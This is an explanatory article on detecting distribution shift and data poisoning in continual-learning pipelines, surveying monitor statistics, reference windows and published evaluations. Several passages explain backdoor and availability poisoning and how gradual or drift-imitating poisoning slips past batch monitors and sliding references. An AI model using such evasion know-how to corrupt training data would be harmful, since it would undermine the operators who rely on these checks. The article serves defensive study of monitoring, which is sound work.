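# Detecting distribution shift and poisoning in continual learning data streams

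## Training on a stream of data, and the monitor placed before it

Continual learning is the practice of training one model repeatedly on data that arrives over time, instead of once on a fixed dataset. It suits models whose subject keeps changing, such as those that rank advertisements or flag fraudulent payments. The new data comes in batches, which the operator checks and then trains on one at a time. A batch might be one day's records. Training this way lets the model improve with each batch, but the model can also learn from any faults in that batch. The data may change without anyone tampering with it, because people start to behave differently or a sensor breaks. This is called distribution shift. Someone may also insert or alter records to change what the model learns, which is called poisoning.

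Nobody can read millions of new records before each round of training, so a common safeguard is an automatic monitor between the stream and the model. It reduces each incoming batch to a few summary statistics, such as a mean or a histogram, compares them with those of earlier batches, and blocks or filters the batch when the difference is too large.

### A ranking model and an image classifier

In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) describe a model that predicts whether a user will click on an advertisement. It serves part of a real-time bidding system that handles roughly a hundred thousand requests per second. To decide how often to retrain it, they froze its weights and tested it on days further and further from the end of its training data. Its advantage over the existing production system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day, a noticeable loss given that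 the whole gain over the older model was 0.81% in their main comparison. They now continue training the model every day on the latest three days of records, so each day's records are used in about three updates. Google trains its advertising models in a similar way on a larger scale. According to *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (2025), the models first train on several years of records in a few days, and then on new records as fast as users produce them.

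Research on continual learning more often uses image classifiers. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) split CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes each. Each task is one batch. The classifier trains on the tasks in order, without access to pictures from earlier tasks, and at the end has to tell all ten classes apart.

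Training on a stream is hard even when all the data is clean, because training on new classes tends to overwrite what the network learned about old ones. This is usually called catastrophic forgetting. The same network reached 93.1% accuracy when trained on all ten classes together and 60.5% when trained on them in sequence, even with a method designed to limit forgetting. Two families of methods are meant to reduce this loss. Regularisation penalises moving away from the previous model. Replay keeps some old examples and mixes them in with the new ones.

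### How a bad batch outlasts its day

How long the damage lasts depends on where each round of training begins. *Incremental Learning for Personalized Recommender Systems* (2021) distinguishes three options. A cold start trains on stored data without using any earlier model. A warm start begins with the previous model's weights and trains only on the new batch. Incremental learning also trains only on the new batch, but uses the previous model as a regularising penalty throughout training.

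When a model is retrained from scratch on a fixed window of recent data, a corrupted day stops affecting it once that day leaves the window. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a model that predicts how fast computing jobs will run on different hardware. A nightly process retrains it on the last 30 days of data, about 750,000 job attempts, so a corrupted day affects the model for about a month.

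No such date exists when each model starts from the last one. The ranking models at LinkedIn, as *LiRank* (2024) sets out, minimise the loss on the new data plus a penalty of the form

(λ/2) (w − wₜ₋₁)ᵀ H (w − wₜ₋₁),

where w stands for the new weights, wₜ₋₁ for the previous ones, λ for the strength of the penalty, and H for a matrix that makes it costly to change the weights on which the earlier data depended most. The effect is easiest to see in a toy model that stores a single number, its estimate of the centre of the data. Let the loss be half the squared distance from that number to each example, and write h for the combined strength of the penalty. The minimum then lies at

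wₜ = (mₜ + h wₜ₋₁) / (1 + h),

where mₜ is the mean of the new batch. With h = 4, the new estimate is one fifth new batch and four fifths old estimate. A batch whose mean is wrong by 1 moves the estimate by 0.2 at once, and after seven clean batches an error of 0.04 is still there. A larger h makes the first error smaller and the recovery slower.

Neural networks may not recover so smoothly. Pawlak and colleagues used an ordinary image distortion, such as blurring, to corrupt every training picture of one of the two classes in the third of their five tasks. The network could then separate the classes by picture quality and ignore their content. By the end of the sequence, accuracy had fallen from 62.3% to 43.8% on the two earlier tasks and from 63.9% to 50.2% on the two later tasks, whose pictures were clean. When the network trained on the same corrupted pictures together with all the other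 classes, accuracy on those other classes changed by less than half a point, so the damage to other tasks came from training in sequence. When both classes of the third task were distorted alike, accuracy fell by only 3.2 points on the earlier tasks and did not fall on the later ones. The experiment assumes that the operator keeps no old pictures; storing clean ones brings the results closer to those of joint training.

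In production, a model trained on corrupted data can also lose accuracy a second time when the data is repaired. In *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) give an example from Meta, where they built a monitor of this kind. If a new release of the Facebook app breaks audio, the records from everyone who installs it contain wrong values for audio features, and the model that ranks the news feed trains on them. When engineers repair the audio, the model's accuracy drops again because it has adapted to the broken version. Engineers at Meta often take longer to find and fix such a bug than the interval between retraining rounds.

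An obvious precaution is to test each new model before using it. *Trinity* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft does this on its MSN pages. Each day's new recommendation model replaces the old one only if it ranks items better and its predicted click rates stay close to the real ones. On a newly designed page with few experienced users, the chance that the model ranked a clicked item above an unclicked one was 73% with this check and 54% without it. Guessing would give 50%.

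But the check scores both models on data from the same day the new model has just trained on. If that data is corrupt, the score favours whichever model fits the corruption. Shankar and colleagues note that a held-out part of a corrupted day is probably corrupted too, so a damaged model passes. Pawlak and colleagues observed this in their classifier, which scored reasonably on validation images from the poisoned task but much worse on clean ones. The data therefore needs to be tested as well as the model.

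### Shifts in the data

A supervised model learns to predict a label Y from an input X. The data has a joint distribution that one can factor in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y).

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses the factors to sort shifts by what changes. In covariate shift the inputs change, while the relation of label to input stays the same. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give the example of a weather model that trained on autumn data and then receives winter data. In label shift the proportions of the labels change, while each label goes with the same sort of input as before: during an influenza season more patients have influenza, with the usual symptoms. In concept drift the relation of label to input changes, as when a new strain appears and familiar symptoms point to a different illness.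 (Many authors use "concept drift" for shifts of every kind.)

These differences determine what a monitor can detect. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) point out that a monitor can detect changes in the inputs without labels, but typically needs labels to detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Some labels, such as whether a user clicks, arrive within seconds, but others, such as whether a borrower repays a loan, may take years. Even with labels, a change in class proportions alone can trigger a detector that tracks the model's error rate, although the boundary between the classes is still valid, as *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains.

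Shifts also differ in speed. A sudden shift replaces the old distribution at once, as the start of the COVID-19 pandemic did with shopping habits. In a gradual shift, the old and new distributions coexist while the share of the new one grows, as when buyers move to a new payment method. Some authors reserve the word "incremental" for a distribution that moves through intermediate states, as a climate does. Gradual and incremental shifts pose much the same problem for a monitor, because neighbouring batches differ very little even when the total change is large. A recurring shift brings back an earlier state, such as holiday shopping every December. An operator who compares December only with November will mistake the recurring shift for a new one.

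### Poisoning and its aims

NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, classifies poisoning by what the attacker wants. Availability poisoning is meant to reduce accuracy generally, so that the model becomes useless. In an early attack, researchers trained a spam filter on spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to reject legitimate mail. Targeted poisoning is meant to cause a chosen error on a few inputs without changing the model's other behaviour. Backdoor poisoning plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In the first published case, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The classifier then put any image with the patch into the attacker's chosen class.

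Availability poisoning usually shows in ordinary accuracy figures, because it has to do a lot of damage to succeed. Targeted and backdoor poisoning leave overall accuracy nearly unchanged, so monitoring it will not reveal them. Availability poisoning can also need a lot of data. In a hundred-class version of the experiment by Pawlak and colleagues, distorting every picture in half of one task's classes (5% of all the training data) did far more harm than distorting four fifths of those pictures. Continual learning makes it easier to concentrate poisoned data in this way. An attacker who supplies a negligible part of all the data may still supply most of one small batch, so ν, the fraction of incoming data that the attacker controls, can be high for that batch.

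### The monitor as a loop

Shankar and colleagues built their system around stored summaries of each day's data. In outline, a monitor of this type repeats four steps for every batch.

1. Summarise the batch: compute one or more summary statistics from it.
2. Compare them with the reference, which is the past data or its stored summaries.
3. Test whether the difference exceeds a threshold, and raise an alarm if it does.
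4. Respond: train on the batch, block it, or remove part of it. If the batch is accepted, its summary usually joins the reference.

Suppose each batch holds 1,000 independent examples, and the monitor tracks the batch mean of one numerical feature, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in ordinary data. The batch mean varies around 0 even when the source hasn't changed, because each batch is a different random sample. The standard error is the standard deviation of the batch mean across many batches from the same source. For n independent examples, it equals the standard deviation of a single example divided by √n, which here is 1/√1000, or about 0.032. About 95% of batches from an unchanged source will therefore have a mean between −0.062 and 0.062. A mean of 0.02 is unremarkable, but a mean of 0.2 is more than six standard errors from 0 and would almost never occur by chance.

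Real batches scatter more than this, since records from the same user resemble one another and weekends differ from weekdays. One remedy is to estimate the scatter from past batches. Shankar and colleagues give a simple rule that accepts today's value if it lies within z standard deviations of the average, with both the average and the standard deviation computed from the last seven daily values. If the past seven batch means in the example have a standard deviation of 0.032 and z is 3, the rule accepts values within about 0.095 of their average.

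An alarm can call for opposite responses. In the general algorithm that Khan and Sadaoui describe for detectors based on a model's errors, an alarm starts retraining, because the designer assumes that the world has changed and the model is out of date. At Meta, an alarm is a reason to keep a retrained model out of service, because the designer suspects that the data is broken. Shankar and colleagues explain that blocking too often leaves a stale model in production, while blocking too little lets a broken one through.

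### Real change and imitated change

The choice becomes harder once an attacker is involved. A batch mean of 0.1 in the example lies about three standard errors from 0. The whole population may have moved by 0.1, in which case the model should adapt, or someone may have replaced 50 of the 1,000 examples with examples whose value is 2. A histogram would show the replacements as a spike at 2, but an attacker can avoid the spike by spreading out the inserted values.

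If a poisoned batch follows exactly the distribution that a genuine change would produce, no statistic computed from the batch can distinguish the two. A detector that blocks 90% of such poisoned batches will also block 90% of the batches produced by the genuine change.

Much of the work on drift ignores the possibility that an attacker caused it. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, criticise this work for treating drift as a benign change that an update will fix, although they focus on attackers who disguise inputs to a finished model. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, apply the criticism to training data. They argue that existing detectors cannot tell real drift from false drift, so an attacker can make a model adapt to a change that never happened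 or slow its adaptation to one that did. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, find the same problem in their mathematical analysis, where malicious changes become "statistically indistinguishable from legitimate task shifts".

NIST describes a practical case in industrial plants, where operators often retrain the systems that detect attacks because normal sensor readings drift as the plant runs. An attacker can feed in false readings during retraining so that the detector treats them as normal when the real attack comes. Never retraining the detector would prevent this, but the detector would soon be out of date. An attacker may also avoid triggering the monitor through gradual poisoning, which spreads the change over many batches so that none stands out. To tell a genuine change from poisoning that imitates it well, the operator needs information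 from outside the batch, such as who supplied the examples or a trusted set of clean data that never passed through the stream.

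## What is measured in each batch

A monitor compares summary statistics of the batches, so it cannot distinguish two batches whose statistics match. The choice of statistics therefore determines which changes the monitor can detect.

### One feature at a time

The simplest statistic is the share of missing values in a feature. It takes one counter per feature and changes when a sensor fails or a data source stops responding. *Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023), a study of data pipelines at Microsoft, describes an incident at Google in which a network outage caused requests to time out and missing values in one column to rise sharply. Many such rises are harmless, though. Shankar and colleagues report that engineers at Meta first set alerts for any feature whose share of non-missing values fell by more than 30%, but silenced them because so many were false.

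The mean and standard deviation need only a count, a sum and a sum of squares, which a program can collect in one pass over the batch. Both respond to changes in the values that are present. In another Google incident described by Tu and colleagues, a program began to record the age of web documents in hours instead of days. No value was missing, but a document 30 days old now had an age of 720. A few extreme values can move the mean without affecting the model much. In a batch of 1,000 examples, one stray value of 200 raises the mean by 0.2, as much as adding 0.2 to every value would.

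A distribution can also change while its mean and standard deviation stay the same. If half the values are −1 and half are 1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, exactly as for a standard bell curve. Quantiles distinguish the two. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the data lies. A quarter of the bell curve lies below −0.67, whereas the lowest quarter of the two-valued data is all at −1. A histogram, which counts the values in each of several intervals, also works. With 20 intervals for each of 10,000 features, it needs 200,000 counts per batch, which is still very little compared with the data itself. For text values, the monitor can count how often each value occurs. These counts would have caught a change at Amazon, also in Tu and colleagues' list, where a column of language codes switched from "en-gb" to "en-GB".

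### Two features whose correlation reverses

All of these statistics treat each feature separately. Suppose a payment company records whether each payment is large or small and whether the account is old or new, and the shares change as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Small payment, new account | 45% | 5% |
| Small payment, old account | 5% | 45% |
| Large payment, new account | 5% | 45% |
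| Large payment, old account | 45% | 5% |

Statistics computed on each feature separately can miss a change in how features occur together. For example, suppose that in two periods half the payments are large and half come from new accounts. The mean, quantiles and histogram of each feature are the same in both periods, but large payments from new accounts, which a fraud model should detect, are nine times as common in the second. If large payments and old accounts are coded as 1, and small payments and new accounts as −1, the average product of the two features is their correlation, which falls from 0.8 to −0.8.

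A monitor can store the average product of every pair of features, but 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs. Even all of these averages can miss a shift. For example, if three features each take the values −1 and 1, the product of all three can switch from always 1 to always −1 while every pair stays uncorrelated.

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) note in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* that a change in correlation alone is nearly impossible for people to spot without a machine. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) cite controlled experiments by Hinder's group in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*. In those experiments, testing each feature separately detected such changes little better than chance. Tests that compared all features jointly did not have this problem.

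### Labels and predictions

If labels arrive with the data, the monitor can calculate the share of each class. This takes almost no computation and responds directly to label shift, but it misses changes that cancel out. For example, an attacker who relabels 50 fraudulent payments as legitimate and 50 legitimate ones as fraudulent leaves both shares unchanged.

When labels arrive late, a monitor can track the model's predictions instead. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. For months it flags about 0.1% of patients, and then in January it flags 5%. Since the model is the same, its inputs must have changed.

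If the change is a label shift, one can say more. Write y for the true label, ŷ for the prediction, p for the old distribution and q for the new one. Then

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ | y) q(y),

where the sum runs over the possible labels y. Suppose the model flags 80% of patients who have pneumonia and 2% of those who don't. If 5% of patients are ill, it flags 0.80 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 5.9% of them. Anyone who observes the 5.9% can work backwards to the true share, (5.9 − 2) / (80 − 2) = 5%. The model can be biased or inaccurate, as long as it flags ill and healthy patients at different rates. With more classes, the corresponding condition is that the confusion matrix, which records how often the model predicts each class for each true class, has an inverse.

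Lipton and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits by removing some of the fives from one part of the data. When half of the fives were removed, a test on the classifier's outputs detected the difference more often than a test on the images did, and nearly as often as a test on the true labels. The method is weaker outside label shift. A change in a fixed model's predictions still shows that the inputs have changed, but the inputs can also change without changing the predictions.

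Most classifiers output a probability for every class, and these probabilities contain more information than the predicted class alone. If the probability of the top class falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the prediction stays the same but the confidence drops. Recording the probabilities adds little overhead once the model has processed the batch.

In continual learning, the model changes after each batch and would give different predictions on identical data, so the operator has to run the old and new batches through the same saved version of the model.

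### Embeddings

Single pixels or words make poor features. For images and text, a monitor can use embeddings instead: an embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an example, with similar examples usually receiving similar lists. If z₁, …, zₙ are the embeddings in a batch, their mean and covariance are

μ = (1/n) Σ zᵢ and C = (1/(n − 1)) Σ (zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ.

*Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) uses the mean μ and the covariance C to compare datasets of images and of research papers. Each covariance is centred on its own dataset's mean, so moving all the points together changes μ but not C, while a change in spread or correlation changes C. Both μ and C differed in every pair of datasets.

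The embeddings there have 768 components, so μ has 768 numbers and C has 295,296 distinct ones. Small batches give poor estimates of C. If the components were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the estimate of C from a batch of 1,000 examples would have a typical relative error of √(769/999), or 88%, from chance alone. The error of the mean would be 3% of the overall spread. Reducing the error of C to 9% would take 100,000 examples. Real embeddings vary mostly along fewer directions, which makes the problem milder.

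Mean and covariance also don't capture the shape of a distribution. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, compares a hollow ring of points with a filled disc. A ring of radius 1 and an evenly filled disc of radius √2 have the same mean and covariance, so a monitor that stores only these would miss a change from one to the other. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that an attacker can also craft inputs to mislead the embedding network.

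### Loss and weight updates

The average loss on a new batch, computed before training on it, measures how badly the current model predicts the new labels. It requires labels but can detect concept drift. However, it is unreliable as a general monitor of the data. Hinder and colleagues argue in their 2023 survey that the link between loss and drift is loose and depends heavily on the type of model. A change in a feature that the model ignores does not affect the loss, while a batch of difficult but correctly labelled examples raises it.

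*What Changed?* (2026) tested detectors that track a model's errors on artificial streams of 20,000 examples. When the sensitivity was low enough to avoid alarms on unchanging streams, one detector missed every change in one family of streams and another missed 60% of them. All the detectors that could be set this way still raised alarms when the inputs changed but the rule for labelling them did not.

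Averaging also dilutes sparse poisoning. If the loss is 0.3 on ordinary examples and 5 on mislabelled ones, a batch with 0.5% mislabelled examples has an average loss of 0.32.

The statistic that takes the most computation is the change that the batch makes to the model. To measure it, the operator trains a copy of the model on the batch and subtracts the old weights from the new ones, Δ = wₜ − wₜ₋₁. The length of Δ measures how far the weights moved, and its direction gives some indication of what the model learned. Researchers call such a difference a task vector, and some use it to look for poison. A substitute that takes less computation is the gradient of the loss at the current weights, which needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Both Δ and the gradient have as many components as the model has weights, possibly billions.

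The data can also change without changing the update. In the toy model that stores one number, the update is Δ = (mₜ − wₜ₋₁) / (1 + h), which depends on the batch only through its mean, mₜ. A batch with half its values at −3 and half at 3 therefore produces the same update as a batch of zeros. In a neural network, the contributions of different examples can cancel similarly.

### The cost of measuring more

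Computing more statistics covers more kinds of change but also raises the chance of a false alarm. If 100 independent statistics each have a 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of unchanged batches will trigger at least one. Real faults can also trigger unnecessary alarms. Shankar and colleagues report that Meta's datasets can have tens of thousands of features and that bugs have almost always corrupted some of them, often with no effect on the model.

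The usual remedy is to make each test stricter, which makes small changes harder to detect. In the earlier example of a batch of 1,000 examples, the mean of a feature has a standard error of 0.032. If only one feature is tested, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, its mean must move by 0.081 to raise an alarm. Keeping the overall rate at 1% across 10,000 features limits each test to a rate of one in a million, so a mean must move by 0.155. Lowering that threshold back to 0.081 takes 3.6 times as many examples.

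Combining the features into one number can still hide a shift in one of them. Suppose the monitor adds up the squared changes in all 10,000 means. A shift of 0.2 in one feature adds 0.04 to the sum, but chance makes the sum vary with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The shift is therefore hard to distinguish from chance, although it would be clear in that feature's own mean. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) shows that whole families of joint tests lose power polynomially as the dimension grows, when the size of the change is matched fairly across dimensions.

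One solution is to compress the data before testing it, but compression may discard the direction in which the data changed. It can also make alarms hard to interpret. An engineer at Meta needs to know which feature broke, and can't tell that from an abnormal mixture of thousands of features. Meta's system therefore groups correlated features and records which features are in each group.

### Failing Loudly and later comparisons

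Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran the best-known comparison of compression methods. They altered test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, two image collections, in ten ways. These included random noise at three strengths; rotation, shifting and zooming, also at three strengths; small perturbations designed to fool a classifier; the removal of images from one class; and combinations of these. The changes affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the eligible images. The detector then tested whether samples of 10 to 10,000 test images differed from clean ones, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

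The table gives the share of shifts detected, averaged over all kinds and sizes. Where a method produced several numbers per image, the figures come from testing each number separately and correcting for multiple tests.

| Data tested | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components (32 directions of greatest variance) | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
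| 32 random projections | 15% | 27% | 55% | 68% |
| Untrained autoencoder (a compressing network with random weights) | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Trained autoencoder | 18% | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifier's class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's predicted class | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| New classifier trained to separate old from new data | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The class probabilities detected shift best at every sample size, even though most of the shifts were not label shifts and so fell outside the theory of Lipton and colleagues. The probabilities did far better than the predicted class alone.

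Average detection rates hide large differences between shifts. Using the class probabilities, the detector caught more than half of the large shifts with only 20 images, but it needed 10,000 to catch 54% of the small ones. Even with 10,000 images, it caught weak noise only 10% of the time. When 50% of the images were altered, 50 images were enough to detect about half the shifts, but when 10% were altered, it took 1,000. An attacker who controls 1% of a batch would be even harder to detect. Rabanser and colleagues do not offer the method as a defence against attackers, and they note that it is easy to construct cases where the inputs change but the compressed data does not.

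Their detector also found a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. This difference did not harm the classifier, so the alarm would not have helped an operator.

Pullu and colleagues closely reproduced the results for raw pixels and random projections, but did not repeat the test on class probabilities. They then used a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, an online marketplace, and compared batches of about 2.75 million rows with a reference on eleven columns, one of them an artificial label. Testing each column separately raised an alarm on every batch, including the unchanged ones. Two columns of identification numbers differed between the reference and the batches because of how the rows had been sampled, and this difference was larger than the one to be detected. A joint test designed for large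 datasets flagged 80% of the affected batches and 3% of the unaffected ones when the change altered about 5% to 10% of all labels in the stream, taking under three seconds per batch. It flagged none of the affected batches when the change altered 0.3% to 0.6% of labels. These results come from one run per scenario on a single table, but they suggest that a test can miss sparse changes even with millions of rows.

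*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) describes a smaller comparison, in which classifiers trained on one collection of aerial photographs were applied to others. One classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Tests on its embeddings generally detected the shift more often in groups of 64 images than in groups of 16, although one test did well with 16. Methods that scored each image separately were much weaker. They gave a shifted image a more abnormal score than an ordinary one only 71% to 77% of the time, and chance is 50%.

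### Features from a large pretrained model

A model's loss, gradients and embeddings change as it learns, so measurements based on them are unsteady. *LargeMonitor* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate model with fixed weights. The model comes from DINOv3, a family of image networks pretrained without human labels, and it converts every image in a batch into an embedding. A buffer holds the embeddings of recent images, typically 512, as the reference.

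The system then compares the batch with the buffer using one number, centred kernel alignment, which measures how similar their patterns of variation are. A drop that persists over several batches raises an alarm. The exact calculation is unclear, because the printed formula requires the same number of images from the batch and the buffer, while the buffer is supposed to be much larger. Centring in its usual form subtracts each set's own mean, so a shift that moved every embedding by the same amount would leave the score unchanged.

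Yuan and colleagues tested four sizes of DINOv3, from 21 million to 6.7 billion weights. The smallest was enough when the new data contained clearly different classes. On CORe50, where the classes stay the same and the recording conditions change, only the largest had zero detection error by their measure. The results also depended on the threshold, although they describe the method as needing no adjustment for each dataset. With the largest network, the two lowest thresholds gave no error on a collection of sketches but errors of 159 and 5 on CORe50.

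Yuan and colleagues' mixed-shift benchmark is a stream of ten tasks with ten image classes each. Of its nine boundaries, four introduce new classes, three replace photographs with artistic renderings of the same classes, and two introduce corrupted images. They report that the detector marked all nine, after which a second model diagnoses the cause. They support this with a plot of the score over the stream, but give no false-alarm rate or detection delay. The data also changes all at once at each boundary, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch a batch in which only a few images are poisoned.

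## How a batch is compared with history

To compare a batch with the past, a monitor needs a reference and a measure of difference. The choice of reference determines whether the monitor treats a weekend, a trend or a slow change as normal.

### Four kinds of reference

A fixed reference is an early stretch of data that the operator believes to be normal, such as the first month. A growing reference contains all the data so far. A sliding reference contains only the latest batches, such as those from the last seven days. The fourth option is to store a summary of every past batch and compare the new batch with each summary separately.

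The table shows how far a day's mean lies from the reference mean in two simple examples without noise.

| Reference | Mean rises by 0.01 a day from the start | Mean jumps by 0.2 after 100 days and stays there |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (the first day) | 0.1 after 10 days, and still growing | 0.2 indefinitely |
| Growing | 0.1 after 19 days, and still growing | 0.2 at first, 0.1 after another 100 days |
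| Sliding (the last 7 days) | Never more than 0.04 | 0.2 at first, 0 after 7 days |

A sliding reference follows slow change so closely that each batch differs little from it, however far the data eventually moves, and gradual poisoning exploits this. A fixed reference exposes slow change, but after a lasting change it triggers an alarm for every batch until the operator replaces it. With a sliding reference, those alarms stop within a week, which is convenient if the change is genuine but hides a fault that nobody has repaired.

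Seasonal changes can cause false alarms with all three kinds of reference. A fixed reference from winter makes every summer look abnormal, and a growing one averages the seasons together, so the extremes of both look abnormal. A short sliding reference causes alarms when a season or holiday begins and again when it ends. Shankar and colleagues criticise earlier monitors because most compared a day only with the day before or with one pooled history, and so flagged weekends and shopping days such as Black Friday. A monitor that stores each day's summary separately can compare a Saturday with earlier Saturdays. It can still miss slow change, because each batch closely resembles the most recent ones.

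Making the window as long as a known cycle can also prevent the detector from flagging that cycle as a change. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water distribution network by comparing pressure readings in two consecutive windows. With one-day windows, their detector flagged weekends, when people use water differently. With one-week windows, it mainly flagged the leak, because every window contained the same mix of weekdays and weekend. However, one-week windows also hide any other change that repeats exactly every week, which an attacker could exploit.

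Another way to handle a metric that trends or cycles is to check its changes instead of its values. Tu and colleagues give the example of a website whose daily row count grows from 100,000 to about 150,000. The counts have no stable average, but the daily increases of 1,000 to 3,000 do, so their system checks the increases. For a weekly cycle, it checks the difference between each value and the one seven days earlier.

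Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that the drift a detector finds depends partly on the windows of data it compares. In their example, a mean rises in steps from 0 to 10 over 100 time units. If the detector splits this period in the middle, the means of the two halves differ by only about 5. If it splits near one end, it estimates the mean at that end accurately but the mean at the other end badly. A detector reacts faster with short windows and is more stable with long ones, but choosing the right split would require knowing when the data changed.

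### Measuring the difference in one feature

The simplest measure is the standardised difference of means,

d = (m₁ − m₀) / s,

where m₀ is the mean of the reference, m₁ is the mean of the batch and s is the standard deviation of single examples. It gives the size of the change but doesn't show whether chance could explain it. For that, one divides the difference of means by its standard error, s √(1/n₀ + 1/n₁), where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of examples. In the earlier example, a batch of 1,000 with a mean of 0.2 lay more than six standard errors from 0. If the reference is itself only a sample of 1,000 examples, the same difference amounts to 4.5 standard errors, because the reference mean is uncertain too.

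Two other measures use the whole distribution. Let F(x) be the share of values that are at most x. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two curves,

D = max |F₁(x) − F₀(x)|,

and the Wasserstein distance is the area between them,

W = ∫ |F₁(x) − F₀(x)| dx.

W, or earth mover's distance, is also the average distance values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it has the same units as the feature.

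Suppose the reference holds five payments of $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50, and the new batch holds payments of $20, $30, $40, $50 and $110. One fifth of the reference payments are below $20, but none of the new ones are. The gap between the curves stays at 0.2 from $10 to $110, so D = 0.2 and W = 0.2 × $100 = $20. Matching the payments in order gives the same W, since four move by $10 and one by $60, an average of $20. If the largest new payment were $1,010, W would rise to $200 while D stayed at 0.2.

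D therefore responds to how many values have changed, and W also to how far they have moved. Corrupting 1% of a batch can change D by at most 0.01. Yet Shankar and colleagues blame the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test's many false alarms at Meta on small numbers of outliers, which they say can greatly increase the largest gap. The likely explanation is that their version compares 99 percentiles of the two distributions. A few outliers can shift the highest percentile a long way while barely changing the share of values below any point. The Wasserstein distance worked best in their tests.

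The population stability index compares histograms. If pᵢ is the share of reference values in interval i and qᵢ the share of new values, it equals

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

Each term is zero when the shares agree and positive when they differ. If the shares of small, medium and large payments change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%, the index is 0.022 + 0 + 0.041 = 0.063. The index depends on how the operator draws the intervals. It becomes infinite if an interval is empty in one of the histograms, so software usually adds a small amount to every count. The order of the intervals doesn't affect the index, so swapping the medium and large labels in both histograms would leave it unchanged.

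All these measures work on stored summaries. For D and W, a list of percentiles gives a good approximation.

### Comparing all features at once

Measures on single features miss changes in how features occur together. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole examples. It uses a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two examples. A common choice is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)),

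which is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the width σ. With x and x′ from the reference and y and y′ from the new batch,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)],

where E denotes an average over pairs. If the two sets come from the same distribution, examples are about as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. With this kernel and unlimited data it is zero only when the distributions are identical.

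A permutation test shows whether an MMD² value is larger than chance would produce. The program pools the examples from the batch and the history, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD². It repeats this many times, often a thousand. The p-value is the share of splits that give an MMD² at least as large as the original. The test assumes that the examples are interchangeable when nothing has changed, which is doubtful if a batch contains many records from the same user.

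If the reference set is 0 and 1, the new batch is 2 and 3, and σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.80 within each set and 0.22 across them, counting each value's similarity to itself. MMD² is therefore 0.80 + 0.80 − 0.44 = 1.16. The other two ways to divide the four values into pairs give an MMD² of 0.22 and 0.57. The actual division gives the largest of the three, so the p-value is 1/3. With only three possible divisions, the p-value can't be lower, so four values are too few for the test to detect a shift.

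Calculating MMD exactly is slow for large batches because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples. The joint test that worked best in the Trendyol experiment uses an approximation called random Fourier features. It converts each example into a list of the values of randomly chosen cosine functions, then averages the lists over the batch. The squared distance between two batches' averages approximates MMD². Pullu and colleagues used 200 features, so an operator could summarize a batch by storing 200 numbers. The exact calculation took 36 seconds on samples of only 3,000 rows, far longer than the approximation took on whole batches.

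The exact version also flagged 98% of the batches that Pullu and colleagues had left unchanged, although the same program had reproduced published results on images. They suspect the cause was the kernel width, which the program re-estimated for each batch. Every test, even the approximate one, spiked on one unchanged batch. Pullu and colleagues traced the spike to how that batch's boundaries cut across daytime traffic.

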